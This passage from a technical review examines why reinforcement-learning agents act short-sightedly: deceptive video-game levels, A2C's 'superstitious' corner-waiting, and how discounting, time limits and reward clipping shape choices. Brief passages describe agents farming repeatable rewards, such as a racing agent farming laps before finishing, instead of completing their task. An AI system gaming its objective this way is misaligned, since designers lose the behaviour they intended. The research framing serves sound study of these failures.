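### Giving a planner a second goal

If programs fail SisterSaviour because they don't search far enough ahead, more computing time should help. Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues found another way in *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019). They paired OLETS, a strong tree-search program that aims for wins and points, with a second copy that aims for squares the agent has seldom or never visited. Each copy proposes an action and estimates its value, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate.

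OLETS alone won SisterSaviour in 1 of 150 runs, while the pair of copies won 59. The two copies shared the usual 40 milliseconds per move, so the improvement can't have come from extra computation.

Anderson and colleagues say the pair can consider giving up an immediate reward to reach a harder goal. A simpler explanation may be exploration. An agent rescues a hostage by walking onto its square, and an agent whose goal is to visit new squares will do that anyway, without any plan for the scorpions. Invest works similarly, because the agent invests by walking onto a banker. The competition's sample programs averaged 5 points or less there, apparently because they avoided the immediate loss. A combination of four searches, three of which had goals such as exploring or interacting with objects, averaged 123.

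The second goal lowers the win rate in games where wandering is harmful. OLETS alone won 96% of its runs in Plaqueattack, while the pair won 30%. In Chopper, OLETS won 99% and the pair won 76%. Across all 28 games in the study, the pair won slightly less often than OLETS, 54% against 56%, but it won at least one run in 27 games, compared with 25 for OLETS.

In Lemmings, another game in that study, a program may have to give up points to win. The agent has to clear a way to the exit for a stream of small creatures, and it loses a point for each piece of wall it destroys. None of the sample programs won a run. The combined programs that won had the lowest average scores because they kept destroying walls.

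### A learning agent on the same games

In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tried an agent that, unlike the untrained planners, learns from experience and has no simulator. They used A2C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy, which chooses actions, together with a "critic", which predicts the return from the current state. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse.

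The agents learned from the pixels on the screen, with settings that other researchers had developed for Atari games. For each level, Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents from different random starting points, for 5 million frames each. In earlier trials they had trained for 20 million frames and found that the agents normally stopped changing within the first 2 million. They also ran six of the planners for comparison, with about 150 games for each program on each level. The average scores were:

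| Level | A2C | aStar | greedySearch | sampleMCTS | NovelTS | Return42 | YBCriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 5.0 | 3.36 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 3.79 | 3.54 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 17.53 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 190.12 | 10.91 |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 | 392.73 | 298.51 | 329.73 | 300.73 |
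| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 1.92 | −5.15 | 5.73 | 8.75 | −2.66 | 5.2 |

The three DeceptiCoins levels here, which differ from those of 2018, present the same choice between two paths at increasing sizes. They have no piranhas, and the path on the right is always worth more points. A2C learned the first level quickly but took several times longer to learn the second. On the third, it settled on the lower-scoring path and averaged 2 points, while YBCriber averaged 4.

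The recordings suggest how this happened. Early in training, the agent had learned that coins are good but not that taking the near ones would trap it. It tried to collect all of them, moving back and forth between the two paths. An untrained agent starts beside the poorer path and usually stumbles into it, so most of its early reward comes from there. To find out what the other path is worth, it has to pass up coins it already knows how to get.

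The problem probably lies in the learner rather than in discounting. If the richer path is worth twice as much, then with a γ of 0.99 its coins would have to be about 69 steps further away before the poorer path had the higher discounted value, and these levels are small. Bontrager and colleagues note that a person sees one decision between two paths, while A2C has to discover a long series of single moves with no reward until the end. They suggest that the level would be easy for an agent that could treat "walk to that spot" as a single action.

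The paper is inconsistent about how many levels A2C solved. According to the results section, A2C found the best strategy on the first two levels of DeceptiCoins, but the conclusion mentions only one level of one game. The scores may explain the discrepancy. A2C averaged 3.79 on the second level, slightly below YBCriber's 4.0, so it must have missed a coin or taken the wrong path in some playthroughs.

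WaferThinMints was A2C's worst game. In this version a waiter walks around leaving mints at random, sometimes on the agent's own square, and dying costs 20 points. An agent that survives can't have a negative score, so an average of −6.21 means A2C died in more than half of its games. It rushed to the room with the first mints, mostly stayed there, and then tried to avoid mints until they surrounded it. Bontrager and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was using the on-screen bar showing how full the character is. They also note that training had not settled by 5 million frames, so a longer run might have done better.

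### Getting worse by getting better

In Flower, A2C's score rose at first and then fell sharply, although training was supposed to raise it. While the agent was clumsy, it took so long to move between flowers that they had time to grow. As it learned an efficient circuit, it returned to each flower sooner, found it smaller, and earned less.

Returning to flowers sooner lowers the total reward only if they regain value slowly at first. If a flower gained value at a constant rate from the moment of picking, an agent that came back twice as often would get half as much each time and lose nothing. Neither paper gives the growth schedule, but a flower might, for example, be worth nothing for the first 10 steps and then gain a point per step, up to 10 points at step 20. Over 200 steps, an agent with a 20-step circuit would make ten visits and collect 100 points from each flower. With a 12-step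 circuit it would make about 17 visits at 2 points each, for roughly 33 points, and with a 10-step circuit it would get nothing.

A small change in the agent's behaviour won't solve this problem. Picking a half-grown flower gives some reward now, and waiting one more step adds hardly any. Only a long wait adds enough to be worthwhile, and an agent that always picks at once no longer experiences long waits. Bontrager and colleagues call this a failure of delayed gratification, after the experiments in which four-year-olds could have a second marshmallow if they held off eating the first. They add that training in effect overwrote what the slower agent had learned from experience, because the agent's estimates came to reflect its new speed.

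Every planner except greedySearch scored higher on Flower than A2C. Bontrager and colleagues think the planners were probably just bad at collecting flowers, like the untrained agent, and did not wait on purpose. They didn't test this, and aStar's score, more than two and a half times A2C's, seems high for an accident.

Whether A2C failed depends on the paper's standard. The 2018 standard for Flower was a score of 30, and A2C averaged 229, although the level may have had more seeds when A2C played it. For Invest, the 2018 standard was to invest any amount without losing, which A2C also did. Bontrager and colleagues compared A2C with the best possible play, a much harder test.

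### Waiting in the corner

In Invest, all five A2C agents learned the same odd routine. They collected the coins, gave 3 points to the Green banker, and ran to a far corner on the right side of the level, some always to the top one and others always to the bottom. They waited there until the banker came back, invested again, and returned to the corner. The corner has no effect on the payment, and waiting beside the banker's spot would have let them invest more often.

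Early in training, the agents bumped into all three bankers by accident and scored fairly well. Then they learned that touching a banker lost them points, and they stopped doing it, first with Blue, then with Red and finally with Green, while their scores fell. The loss is immediate and the repayment comes much later, so the algorithm at first connected only the loss with the action. The agents eventually learned to predict Green's repayment, which has the shortest delay, and began to invest with Green again.

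How much the agents lost by ignoring the other bankers depends on which paper's figures are correct. In the 2018 description, Green turns 3 points into 8 after a random delay. Bontrager and colleagues report that Green turns 3 into 5 after 30 ticks (steps of the game's clock), Red turns 7 into 15 after 60, and Blue turns 5 into 10 after 90. The ensemble study gives the same figures. By those figures, Red earns about 0.13 points per tick and Green only 0.07. If Green returned 8 after the same 30 ticks, it would earn about 0.17, the most of the three. In either case, the best strategy is to use all three as often as possible.

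Bontrager and colleagues call the routine a superstition. They compare it to a 1948 experiment in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons automatically, whatever the birds did, and the pigeons developed elaborate movements, as if the movements produced the food. On this reading, the agent happened to be in the corner when it received an early reward, and training then reinforced going there.

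The same paper contains a second explanation, which fits the evidence better. The walk to the corner takes about as long as the Green banker's delay. When the banker disappears, the screen shows that a payment is due but not when. An agent that can't remember how long it has waited can't tell the first tick of the wait from the twenty-ninth unless something visible changes, but it can change its own position. If it walks a fixed route, its position shows how much time has passed, and the critic can then learn that payments come at the far end of the route.

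Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found direct evidence that agents can do this. They trained agents to watch two signals on a screen, measure the time between them, and then wait for the same length of time before moving their gaze to a target. Agents with a memory kept their gaze almost still during the interval. Agents without one also learned the task, though somewhat less accurately. They moved their gaze along a fixed path and used their position on it to measure the time.

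All five agents chose distant corners on the same side of the level. If the choice were pure accident, their spots would probably have been scattered across the level, near and far. Bontrager and colleagues also suggest that the agents might have learned to use the slower bankers on a larger board, where they could have walked far enough away. Nobody seems to have tried this, or the more telling test of putting a visible timer on the screen. An agent that goes to the corner to keep track of time should stop going there once it can see a timer.

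Even a useful clock can leave the agent with a fragile strategy. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a general problem called policy confounding, in which an agent's own behaviour creates a correlation that it then relies on. An agent that always goes to the corner after investing will find that being in the corner predicts a payment. The correlation holds until something forces the agent off its usual route. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, stresses that an agent can fail this way even in the environment it trained in, just by reaching a familiar place in a new way.

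For all its oddity, the routine earned more than five of the six planners did. Only Return42 scored higher.

### How far the results reach

The designers of these games knew how the programs worked and built levels to exploit their weaknesses. Anderson and colleagues think they could build a game to defeat any program on their list. The experiments therefore show that early rewards can mislead many kinds of agent, but not how often this happens in games made for other purposes.

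The time limit also matters, because a planner with 40 milliseconds per move can't look very far ahead. Bontrager and colleagues say that this forces planners to be somewhat greedy. A failure at SisterSaviour under these conditions doesn't mean that the same algorithm would fail with a minute per move. Neither study reports how the results on these games change with more time, so we can't tell which levels are just too large to search within the limit and which would stay hard without it.

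The evidence on learning comes from one 2016 algorithm, A2C, with default settings and five training runs per level. Bontrager and colleagues chose it because it was widely used, and they expected that existing modifications could solve some of the games. An algorithm with a memory or a bonus for exploring would be an obvious one to try on Invest and the third level of DeceptiCoins.

Newer agents have played these games, but the results are hard to interpret. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, converted 118 GVGAI games into text so that language models could play them. At each step the model gets the rules in English, some advice on strategy and a map of the current state, with no record of earlier moves. They ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the whole collection, with two attempts at each of up to five levels per game. It won about 10% of its games overall, but did far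 better on several of the deceptive ones:

| Game | Games won by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| DeceptiZelda | 100% |
| Flower | 100% |
| Butterflies | 80% |
| DeceptiCoins | 60% |
| SisterSaviour | 50% |
| Invest | 0% |
| WaferThinMints | 0% |

Most of these figures don't show whether the model avoided the trap. Both paths in DeceptiCoins lead to a win, as does the safe exit in DeceptiZelda, so a model could take the poorer option every time and still win every game. The model also won every game of what seems to be the version of WaferThinMints with an exit, but it could have done so without eating nine mints.

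SisterSaviour is more informative because an agent can win it only by rescuing all the hostages first. GPT-4o-mini won half its games, whereas OLETS had won 1 in 150, but the first figure is rough because the model played ten games at most. The model may have done better because it could read the rules, so it didn't have to discover the value of a rescue by searching far enough ahead. Reading the rules did not help it in Invest, where it won none of its games even though an agent only has to stay out of debt until time runs out. It may have kept investing until it had nothing left, but Li and colleagues don't describe those games.

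They tested eight other models, several much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, but only on six games outside the deceptive set. In one of these, the crate-pushing puzzle Sokoban, GPT-4o-mini never won and Gemini-3-flash won 68% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's results on the deceptive games are therefore a poor guide to how stronger models would do on them.

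## Discount factors, time limits and reward clipping

The traps in *Deceptive Games* fooled programs that searched or learned too little. Even a perfect learner can make the same choices if its training objective gives too little weight to finishing. Discounting, episode time limits and a cap on reward size can each have this effect. Researchers often choose these settings to make training work rather than to describe what they want from the game.

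### Discounting at the fork

At the fork, the agent reaches the coin on its first step and the exit on its fifth. The coin therefore counts in full, while four steps of extra delay reduce the exit's value to 10γ⁴. With a single coin, the exit wins when

$$10\gamma^4 > 1, \quad \text{or } \gamma > 0.56 \text{ approximately.}$$

If the coin respawns every five steps and the episode never ends, the left path is worth

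$$1 + \gamma^5 + \gamma^{10} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^5}$$

The exit is then worth more only for γ between about 0.57 and 0.98. (If the exit were one step further away, its value would be 10γ⁵. It would beat a single coin for γ above about 0.63 and a respawning coin for γ between about 0.65 and 0.98.)

| γ | Discount horizon | Exit | Single coin | Respawning coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.63 | 1 | 1.03 |
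| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.56 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.61 | 1 | 20.40 |

The discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far into the future rewards still carry substantial weight. For γ close to 1, a reward 1/(1−γ) steps away keeps a little over a third of its weight. Discounting ranks policies exactly as they would rank without discounting in a game that has a probability of 1−γ of ending after each step. Such a game lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so discounting works like a soft time limit. The respawning coin becomes worth more than the exit once the horizon passes about 43 steps, which is close to the 46 steps at which ten undiscounted coins equal the exit's reward.

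Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gets the agent to the exit in both versions of the game, but raising it further to 0.99 sends the agent left again if the coin respawns. A higher γ resolves the conflict caused by delayed reward but worsens the conflict caused by being able to collect the coin repeatedly.

Increasing the exit's reward doesn't remove the upper limit on γ. With an exit worth 100, collecting the respawning coin still returns more than finishing when γ is above about 0.998. If the exit is worth less than about 3.4, no discount factor makes finishing the better choice. A designer could set γ within the range that favors finishing, but stopping the coin from respawning would be safer.

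### Learning with several horizons

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses two small forks to show the same reversal in the best action as γ changes. In the "trap-jackpot" fork, the left branch pays 10 at once and the right branch pays 200 four steps later. The left branch is better when γ is below about 0.47, and the right branch is better when γ is above it. In the "hazard" fork, the left branch again pays 10 at once, but the right branch pays nothing on the first step, 50 on the next and −50 on the one after. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

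As the discount factor γ rises, the best choice in the hazard fork changes from left to right and back to left, as it does in the game with the respawning coin. A patient agent should go left in the hazard fork, because the 50 points on the right branch come with an equal loss that a short-sighted agent mostly ignores. In the game with the respawning coin, however, the extra patience leads the agent away from its task.

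Samiei and colleagues also tested which discount factors work best. Their agents had to collect 40 equal rewards scattered in two clusters on a grid, and the main measure was the undiscounted total. A γ of 1 matches that measure exactly, but it wasn't the best setting for training. Agents did best with a horizon of about 16 steps when the clusters were tight and about 32 when the rewards were more spread out. Longer horizons also did better when there were fewer rewards. In another task, where the agent had to reach a single goal worth 40 points, horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well.

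The method uses several discount factors (γ) rather than one. The agent estimates each action's value separately under each γ, and a small network sets the weight of each estimate in the current state. Training adjusts these weights to make the combined estimate as consistent as possible with the undiscounted return.

The researchers ran this agent on three tasks in a row, switching every 4,000 episodes. The last task had a jackpot worth 36 points, which disappeared after 2,116 steps, and eight small rewards worth 4 points in total. The agent learned to reach the jackpot in every run and scored between 36 and 40 out of 40 throughout, but it collected the small rewards less reliably. In four runs of this task, the network favoured discount factors that had worked well on their own, and in five it favoured poorer ones.

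This evidence is promising but early. The agents used tables of values on small grids, and the researchers haven't yet compared the method with other ways of adapting γ. They also reset the exploration rate at each switch and chose a learning rate for each task by hand, so the agent didn't have to detect the change entirely on its own. For the fork, the choice of target matters more. A method that targets the undiscounted total should help an agent pass up a single coin, but not a coin that respawns throughout a long episode.

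### How patient is patient enough?

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ between some threshold γ₀ < 1 and 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) recalls the classical result that such a policy always exists in a finite setting. In that setting, the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy, and the Blackwell-optimal policy belongs to the last interval.

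With a single coin, the fork has two intervals of γ, and going right is Blackwell optimal because it is best for every γ above 0.56. With a respawning coin, there are three intervals, and staying on the left is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell optimality therefore gives "patient enough" an exact meaning, but it doesn't guarantee that a patient agent will finish.

Finishing is guaranteed to come first when the only reward is for success. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for tasks with a step limit and a single reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful attempts take L steps on average, its discounted return for γ near 1 is approximately

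$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets approaches 1 as γ does. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible probability of success and, among policies with that probability, the shortest successful attempts. The agent has no coins to collect repeatedly instead of finishing, and discounting gives it a mild incentive to finish sooner.

Too low a γ can still favour a faster policy over a more reliable one. Suppose one policy succeeds on the second step 90% of the time and otherwise fails, while another always succeeds on the fourth step. With a reward of 1 for success, their expected returns are 0.9γ and γ³, so the reliable policy has the higher return only if γ² exceeds 0.9, or γ is above about 0.95.

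Ayoub and colleagues used this result to shorten the answers of language models that reason through mathematics problems. Each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's reasoning counts as one step, and a correct final answer earns the reward. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, discounted training cut the average answer of Qwen2.5 7B from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. For Llama 3 8B, the average answer fell from 125 tokens to 109, and accuracy went from 80.9% to 81.1%. On the harder MATH problems, both models' answers became more than a fifth shorter, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

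These results show that some discounting can shorten answers without reducing accuracy, but not that any given amount will. For each model and dataset, the researchers picked the γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. In tests on a smaller model, lower discount factors shortened the answers further but could reduce accuracy. The researchers also had to limit how fast the model changed, because otherwise it could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. When they discounted the whole response instead of just the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting that the automatic checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

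Discounting can also push an agent to finish too soon. In *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025), an agent builds formulas one symbol at a time to predict share prices, and chooses when to stop. A γ below 1 rewards shorter formulas regardless of their quality. The researchers tried five values from 0.5 to 1, and 1 worked best.

### Why researchers discount anyway

Researchers usually discount future rewards even in games with a fixed end, mainly because training tends to go better. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with γ below 1, even when the task has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) studies agents that adjust another algorithm's settings while it runs, and reports that larger discount factors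 helped them account for distant consequences but made learning less stable.

Adjusting γ doesn't always speed up learning. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) compares discounting with sending the agent back to the start at random moments. On a navigation task called WindyCliff, these random resets sped up learning without changing the final policy. Changing γ barely affected the speed of learning but did change which policy was optimal.

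A shorter horizon can also help when the agent has little data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate the rules of their environment from experience and then plan as if the estimates were correct. They distinguish the discount factor used to measure performance, which the problem sets, from the one used for planning, which the designer can choose. Even with unlimited computing time, planning with a lower discount factor can produce a policy that performs better by the original measure.

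The reason is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter, so errors in the estimated rules can't affect the agent's choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some estimate of the rules. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number of candidate policies rises from one to at least 256 out of a possible 1,024. A planner choosing from a larger set has more chances to pick a policy that looks good only because of errors in the estimates.

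Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the resulting policy can lose. The limit is made up of one part that shrinks as the planning discount factor approaches the true one, and another that grows with the planning discount factor but shrinks as data accumulate. The best planning discount factor is therefore often between zero and the true value, and it moves towards the true value as the agent gathers data. Experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems, with a true discount factor of 0.99, showed the same pattern.

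In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) extend the argument to agents that learn values directly from experience. They show that, for several algorithms of this kind, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages overfitting. How much a lower γ helps depends on how much data the agent has and how it collected that data.

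A lower γ only helps if the agent can do without the distant rewards it ignores, so these results don't justify a short horizon in every game. The random problems in Jiang and colleagues' experiments offered rewards for every action in every state, so even a short-sighted agent could learn useful differences between actions. But at the fork, an agent with γ below 0.56 will prefer the coin however much data it has.

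### Time limits

Training episodes usually have a maximum length, and rewards that would come after it don't count toward the objective. If episodes in the fork example last four steps, the agent can't reach the exit, so going left for the coin is optimal even with γ = 1.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that how a designer should handle a time limit depends on why it exists. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a game played against the clock. In other cases the task has no limit, and researchers cut episodes short only to give the agent more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues argue that common training methods handle both cases badly.

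When the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap. Jumping earns 1 point, but the agent loses 1 point for every further step in the trap. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent without a clock can't tell which step is the last, so its best plan is never to jump. The racing agent that farms laps before crossing the line needs a clock for the same reason.

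When a time limit exists only for training, the agent should not treat reaching it as the end of the game. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by adding the next reward to the estimated value of the state that follows, a method called bootstrapping. When the game really ends, no state follows, so the algorithm adds zero. Pardo and colleagues recommend that when time runs out, the algorithm should still add the estimated value of the last state, as if play had continued.

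They compared the approaches on a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move cost a point, and episodes lasted only three steps from a random starting square. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal, even when it had too little time to get there. An agent that could see how much time was left went for the nearer goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed put. The agent that continued its estimates past the cut-off learned to go for the more valuable goal, although no episode was long enough to cross much of the grid.

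This works only if the agent sometimes reaches the distant reward. If every four-step episode begins at the fork, the agent never reaches the exit and has no value to pass back. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting positions, so that the agent can learn the exit's value from episodes that begin closer to it and then, step by step, the value of the squares leading there.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and a small bonus for staying upright. With a limit of 300 steps, an agent that could see the time remaining learned to leap forward just before the episode ended. This is the best policy for a 300-step episode, but the robot would fall if the episode continued. Without the time remaining and with γ = 1, the agent learned to stay where it was and collect the bonus for staying upright. The researchers think conflicting value estimates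 caused this, because the same position is worth much more early in an episode than near its end, and an agent that can't see the time remaining can't tell the difference.

After training on 200-step episodes, the agent that continued its estimates past the cut-off learned to hop for at least a million steps. In a task where reward can be farmed, however, this method would have the same drawback as a higher γ, because the agent would also count the points it could farm after the cut-off.

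### Reward clipping

Atari games differ widely in how many points they award, which makes it hard to train on all of them with the same settings. DQN, the first deep reinforcement learning system to learn many of these games, addressed this by clipping each reward to between −1 and 1. A reward of 1,000 points then counts the same as a reward of 1, so the agent learns to maximise how often it scores rather than how many points it earns.

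The game's rewards at the fork are sound, but clipping distorts them by reducing the exit's reward from 10 to 1. The exit's discounted value becomes γ⁴, so the single coin is worth more for every γ below 1, and the two are equal at γ = 1. Raising the exit's reward to 1,000 would change nothing, because clipping would reduce that to 1 as well.

Clipping has nonetheless generally worked well on Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to suit the design of many of these games. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a standard agent trained on 57 games at once reached about 60% of human performance on the median game with clipping and close to 0% without it.

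van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, developed an alternative called Pop-Art. It tracks the typical size of the values the network has to predict and rescales them to a standard range, while adjusting the network so that its existing predictions stay the same. A large reward therefore remains larger than a small one. When the 2018 researchers added Pop-Art to their agent, its median performance rose to 110% with clipping and 101% without.

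In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, far more than eating a pellet. Clipping reduces both rewards to 1, and the agent trained with it showed no preference for ghosts. With Pop-Art in place of clipping, the agent learned to hunt ghosts, and its average score rose from 2,711 to 4,964, compared with 6,952 for a human tester. The comparison between the two agents is imperfect because the clipped agent's scores came from an earlier paper, and Pop-Art changes how the network learns as well as the rewards it learns from. But the change in behaviour is what one would expect once the agent can distinguish large rewards from small ones.

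A higher score in Ms. Pac-Man doesn't mean that the agent finishes more levels, though. A player clears a level by eating the pellets, and chasing ghosts may well be a detour. Van Hasselt and colleagues report scores but not levels cleared, so their results can't show which agent got further.

In Time Pilot, by contrast, the agent that advanced through the game scored less. The agent trained without clipping quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at everything else that moved. It averaged 8,339 points, against 4,870 for the unclipped agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which led both agents to consider only about the next dozen seconds. The large reward for the mothership arrived within that time, while the points lost by leaving a safe and profitable level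 came later. The unclipped agent advanced only because the large early reward was for advancing.

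## Short-sightedness from limits on learning and planning

Even if a designer gets all these settings right, so that finishing the game clearly gives the highest return, an agent at the fork may still take the coin. It has to learn from experience, or work out by planning, that the exit is worth more, and it may commit to the coin before doing either.

### What random play reveals

An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and it judges an action by the rewards that follow. Early in training, an action therefore looks only as good as what random play achieves after it. A move that sets up a win looks worthless if random play almost never completes the win.

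In the version of the fork with four possible moves per step, only one move leads towards the exit. If any wrong move ends the episode, an agent that turns right and then moves at random will make the other four moves correctly once in 256 attempts on average. Turning right therefore earns an average of 10/256, or about 0.04 points, while turning left for the coin earns 1. Turning left looks about 26 times better to this agent, although a competent player would earn ten times as much by turning right. The A2C agents that settled for the poorer path in DeceptiCoins probably had a similar problem.

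Random play isn't always so misleading. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how often it identifies the best action. They used 155 environments, made up of 67 from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated arcade games) and 33 small grid puzzles from MiniGrid. For each environment, they listed every state and the effect of every action in it. The largest had tens of millions of states, even though they kept the task manageable by limiting episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. They could then calculate exactly the best policy and the value of each action when followed by random play.

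In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value under random play is playing optimally. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies, for 5 million steps in each environment:

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| The action that looks best under random play is always optimal | 80 | 24 |
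| It is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO therefore succeeded in 77% of the environments where random play gives the right answer and in 29% of the others.

### The effective horizon

An agent can get past misleading evidence by looking further ahead before it relies on random play. Laidlaw and colleagues analyse this with a deliberately simple learner called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions. It plays each sequence m times, finishing the episode with random moves each time, and averages the total rewards. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves to the next step.

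In a game with A actions per step and T steps per episode, the number of steps GORP has to play is

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k+\log_A m}$$

The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It combines the lookahead depth k and the number of random trials m into one number, which is roughly how many steps of exhaustive lookahead the game requires. It is unrelated to the discount horizon, and Laidlaw and colleagues calculate it with γ = 1.

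At the fork, looking three moves ahead isn't enough. After three correct moves, random play reaches the exit once in 16 attempts and averages 0.63 points, less than the coin is worth. After four correct moves, it reaches the exit one time in four and averages 2.5 points. With k = 4, three random trials per sequence give GORP a 58% chance of seeing the exit at least once, compared with 44% for two trials. The effective horizon is therefore 4 + log₄3, or about 4.8, almost the full length of a five-step game.

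If the designer instead spreads the same 10 points along the route, giving 2 points for each correct move, the first step to the right immediately earns more than the coin. GORP then needs one step of lookahead and one trial, so the effective horizon is 1. By the formula, GORP has to play 100 steps in this game, compared with 19,200 in the original.

Raising the exit's reward from 10 to 300 helps much less. Turning right is then worth 300/256, or about 1.2 points, under random play, so it has the higher average reward even without further lookahead. But the agent can learn this only by reaching the exit, and it needs about 180 random attempts to have an even chance of getting there once. The effective horizon stays at about 4.8.

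Laidlaw and colleagues analyze similar cases in general form. The effective horizon is about as long as the game if only one sequence of actions earns any reward, but if every correct action earns a point, the horizon barely grows with the length of the game, even if all the points come at the end. The delay doesn't affect GORP because it adds up the rewards of whole episodes, and a correct first move still raises the average final score.

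That last result may not hold for every learner. GORP would have counted the delayed repayments in Invest, which the A2C agents at first missed. The effective horizon reflects how rarely random play succeeds, but it could understate the difficulty for algorithms that are slow to link a reward to a much earlier action.

### How well it predicts success

PPO and DQN both solve the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, in under 1.5 million steps of play. The theoretical worst case is about 10²⁵ steps, and for most games the worst case is impractically large. The effective horizon of this 50-step game is at most 10.2.

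Across the environments that PPO solved, the number of steps predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed. For DQN the correlation was 0.74. The best of the earlier measures had correlations of 0.69 for PPO and 0.58 for DQN. The predictions put games in roughly the right order of difficulty but were typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

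The effective horizon also predicted whether an algorithm would find an optimal policy within 5 million steps, and was right 86% of the time for both algorithms. This is a clear improvement for PPO, where the best earlier measure was right 75% of the time, but hardly one for DQN, where an earlier measure was right 85% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right 75% of the time for DQN, which solved 117 of the 155 environments.

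Results were more mixed when Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to the MiniGrid puzzles, creating 77 new versions. They conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect on learning speed, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. A simpler measure, which counts how many steps of future reward an agent must consider, correlated less well for PPO (0.20) but much better for DQN (0.70).

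All the environments are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The measure also does not account for generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one, which is a large part of why neural networks are useful. Even so, GORP, which has no neural network, beat both PPO and DQN on two of seven full-length Atari games and one or the other on three more.

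These experiments counted an agent as failing if it didn't find an optimal policy, whether it settled for a small early reward or never found any reward. The results are good evidence that learners tend to fail where random play is a poor guide to the best actions, but they don't show how often the failure looks like short-sightedness.

### Locking a Sokoban level

An agent that has finished many levels in training no longer depends on random play, but it can still act short-sightedly in a new level if it moves before working out the whole solution. Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, is a good test of this because the player cannot pull boxes. One wrong push can make the level unsolvable, since a box in a corner stays there and a box left in a corridor may block the others.

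In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares. The agent received +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. The first two rewards cancel out, so moving a box on and off a target loses reward overall because of the step penalty.

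The discount factor of 0.97 gives the agent a reason to place boxes early, but placing a box four steps sooner adds at most 0.11 points to the discounted return. The bonus for finishing is worth about 4 points from 30 steps away, the median solution length in the training levels, and 0.26 points from 120 steps away, the time limit in testing. An agent that locks the level to place a box four steps sooner is therefore making a mistake under its own training objective.

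The network has a memory that carries over from one step to the next, and it processes the board three times before each move. It has no simulator and no built-in search procedure. After 2 billion steps of training, it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set labeled "medium".

### Six steps to think

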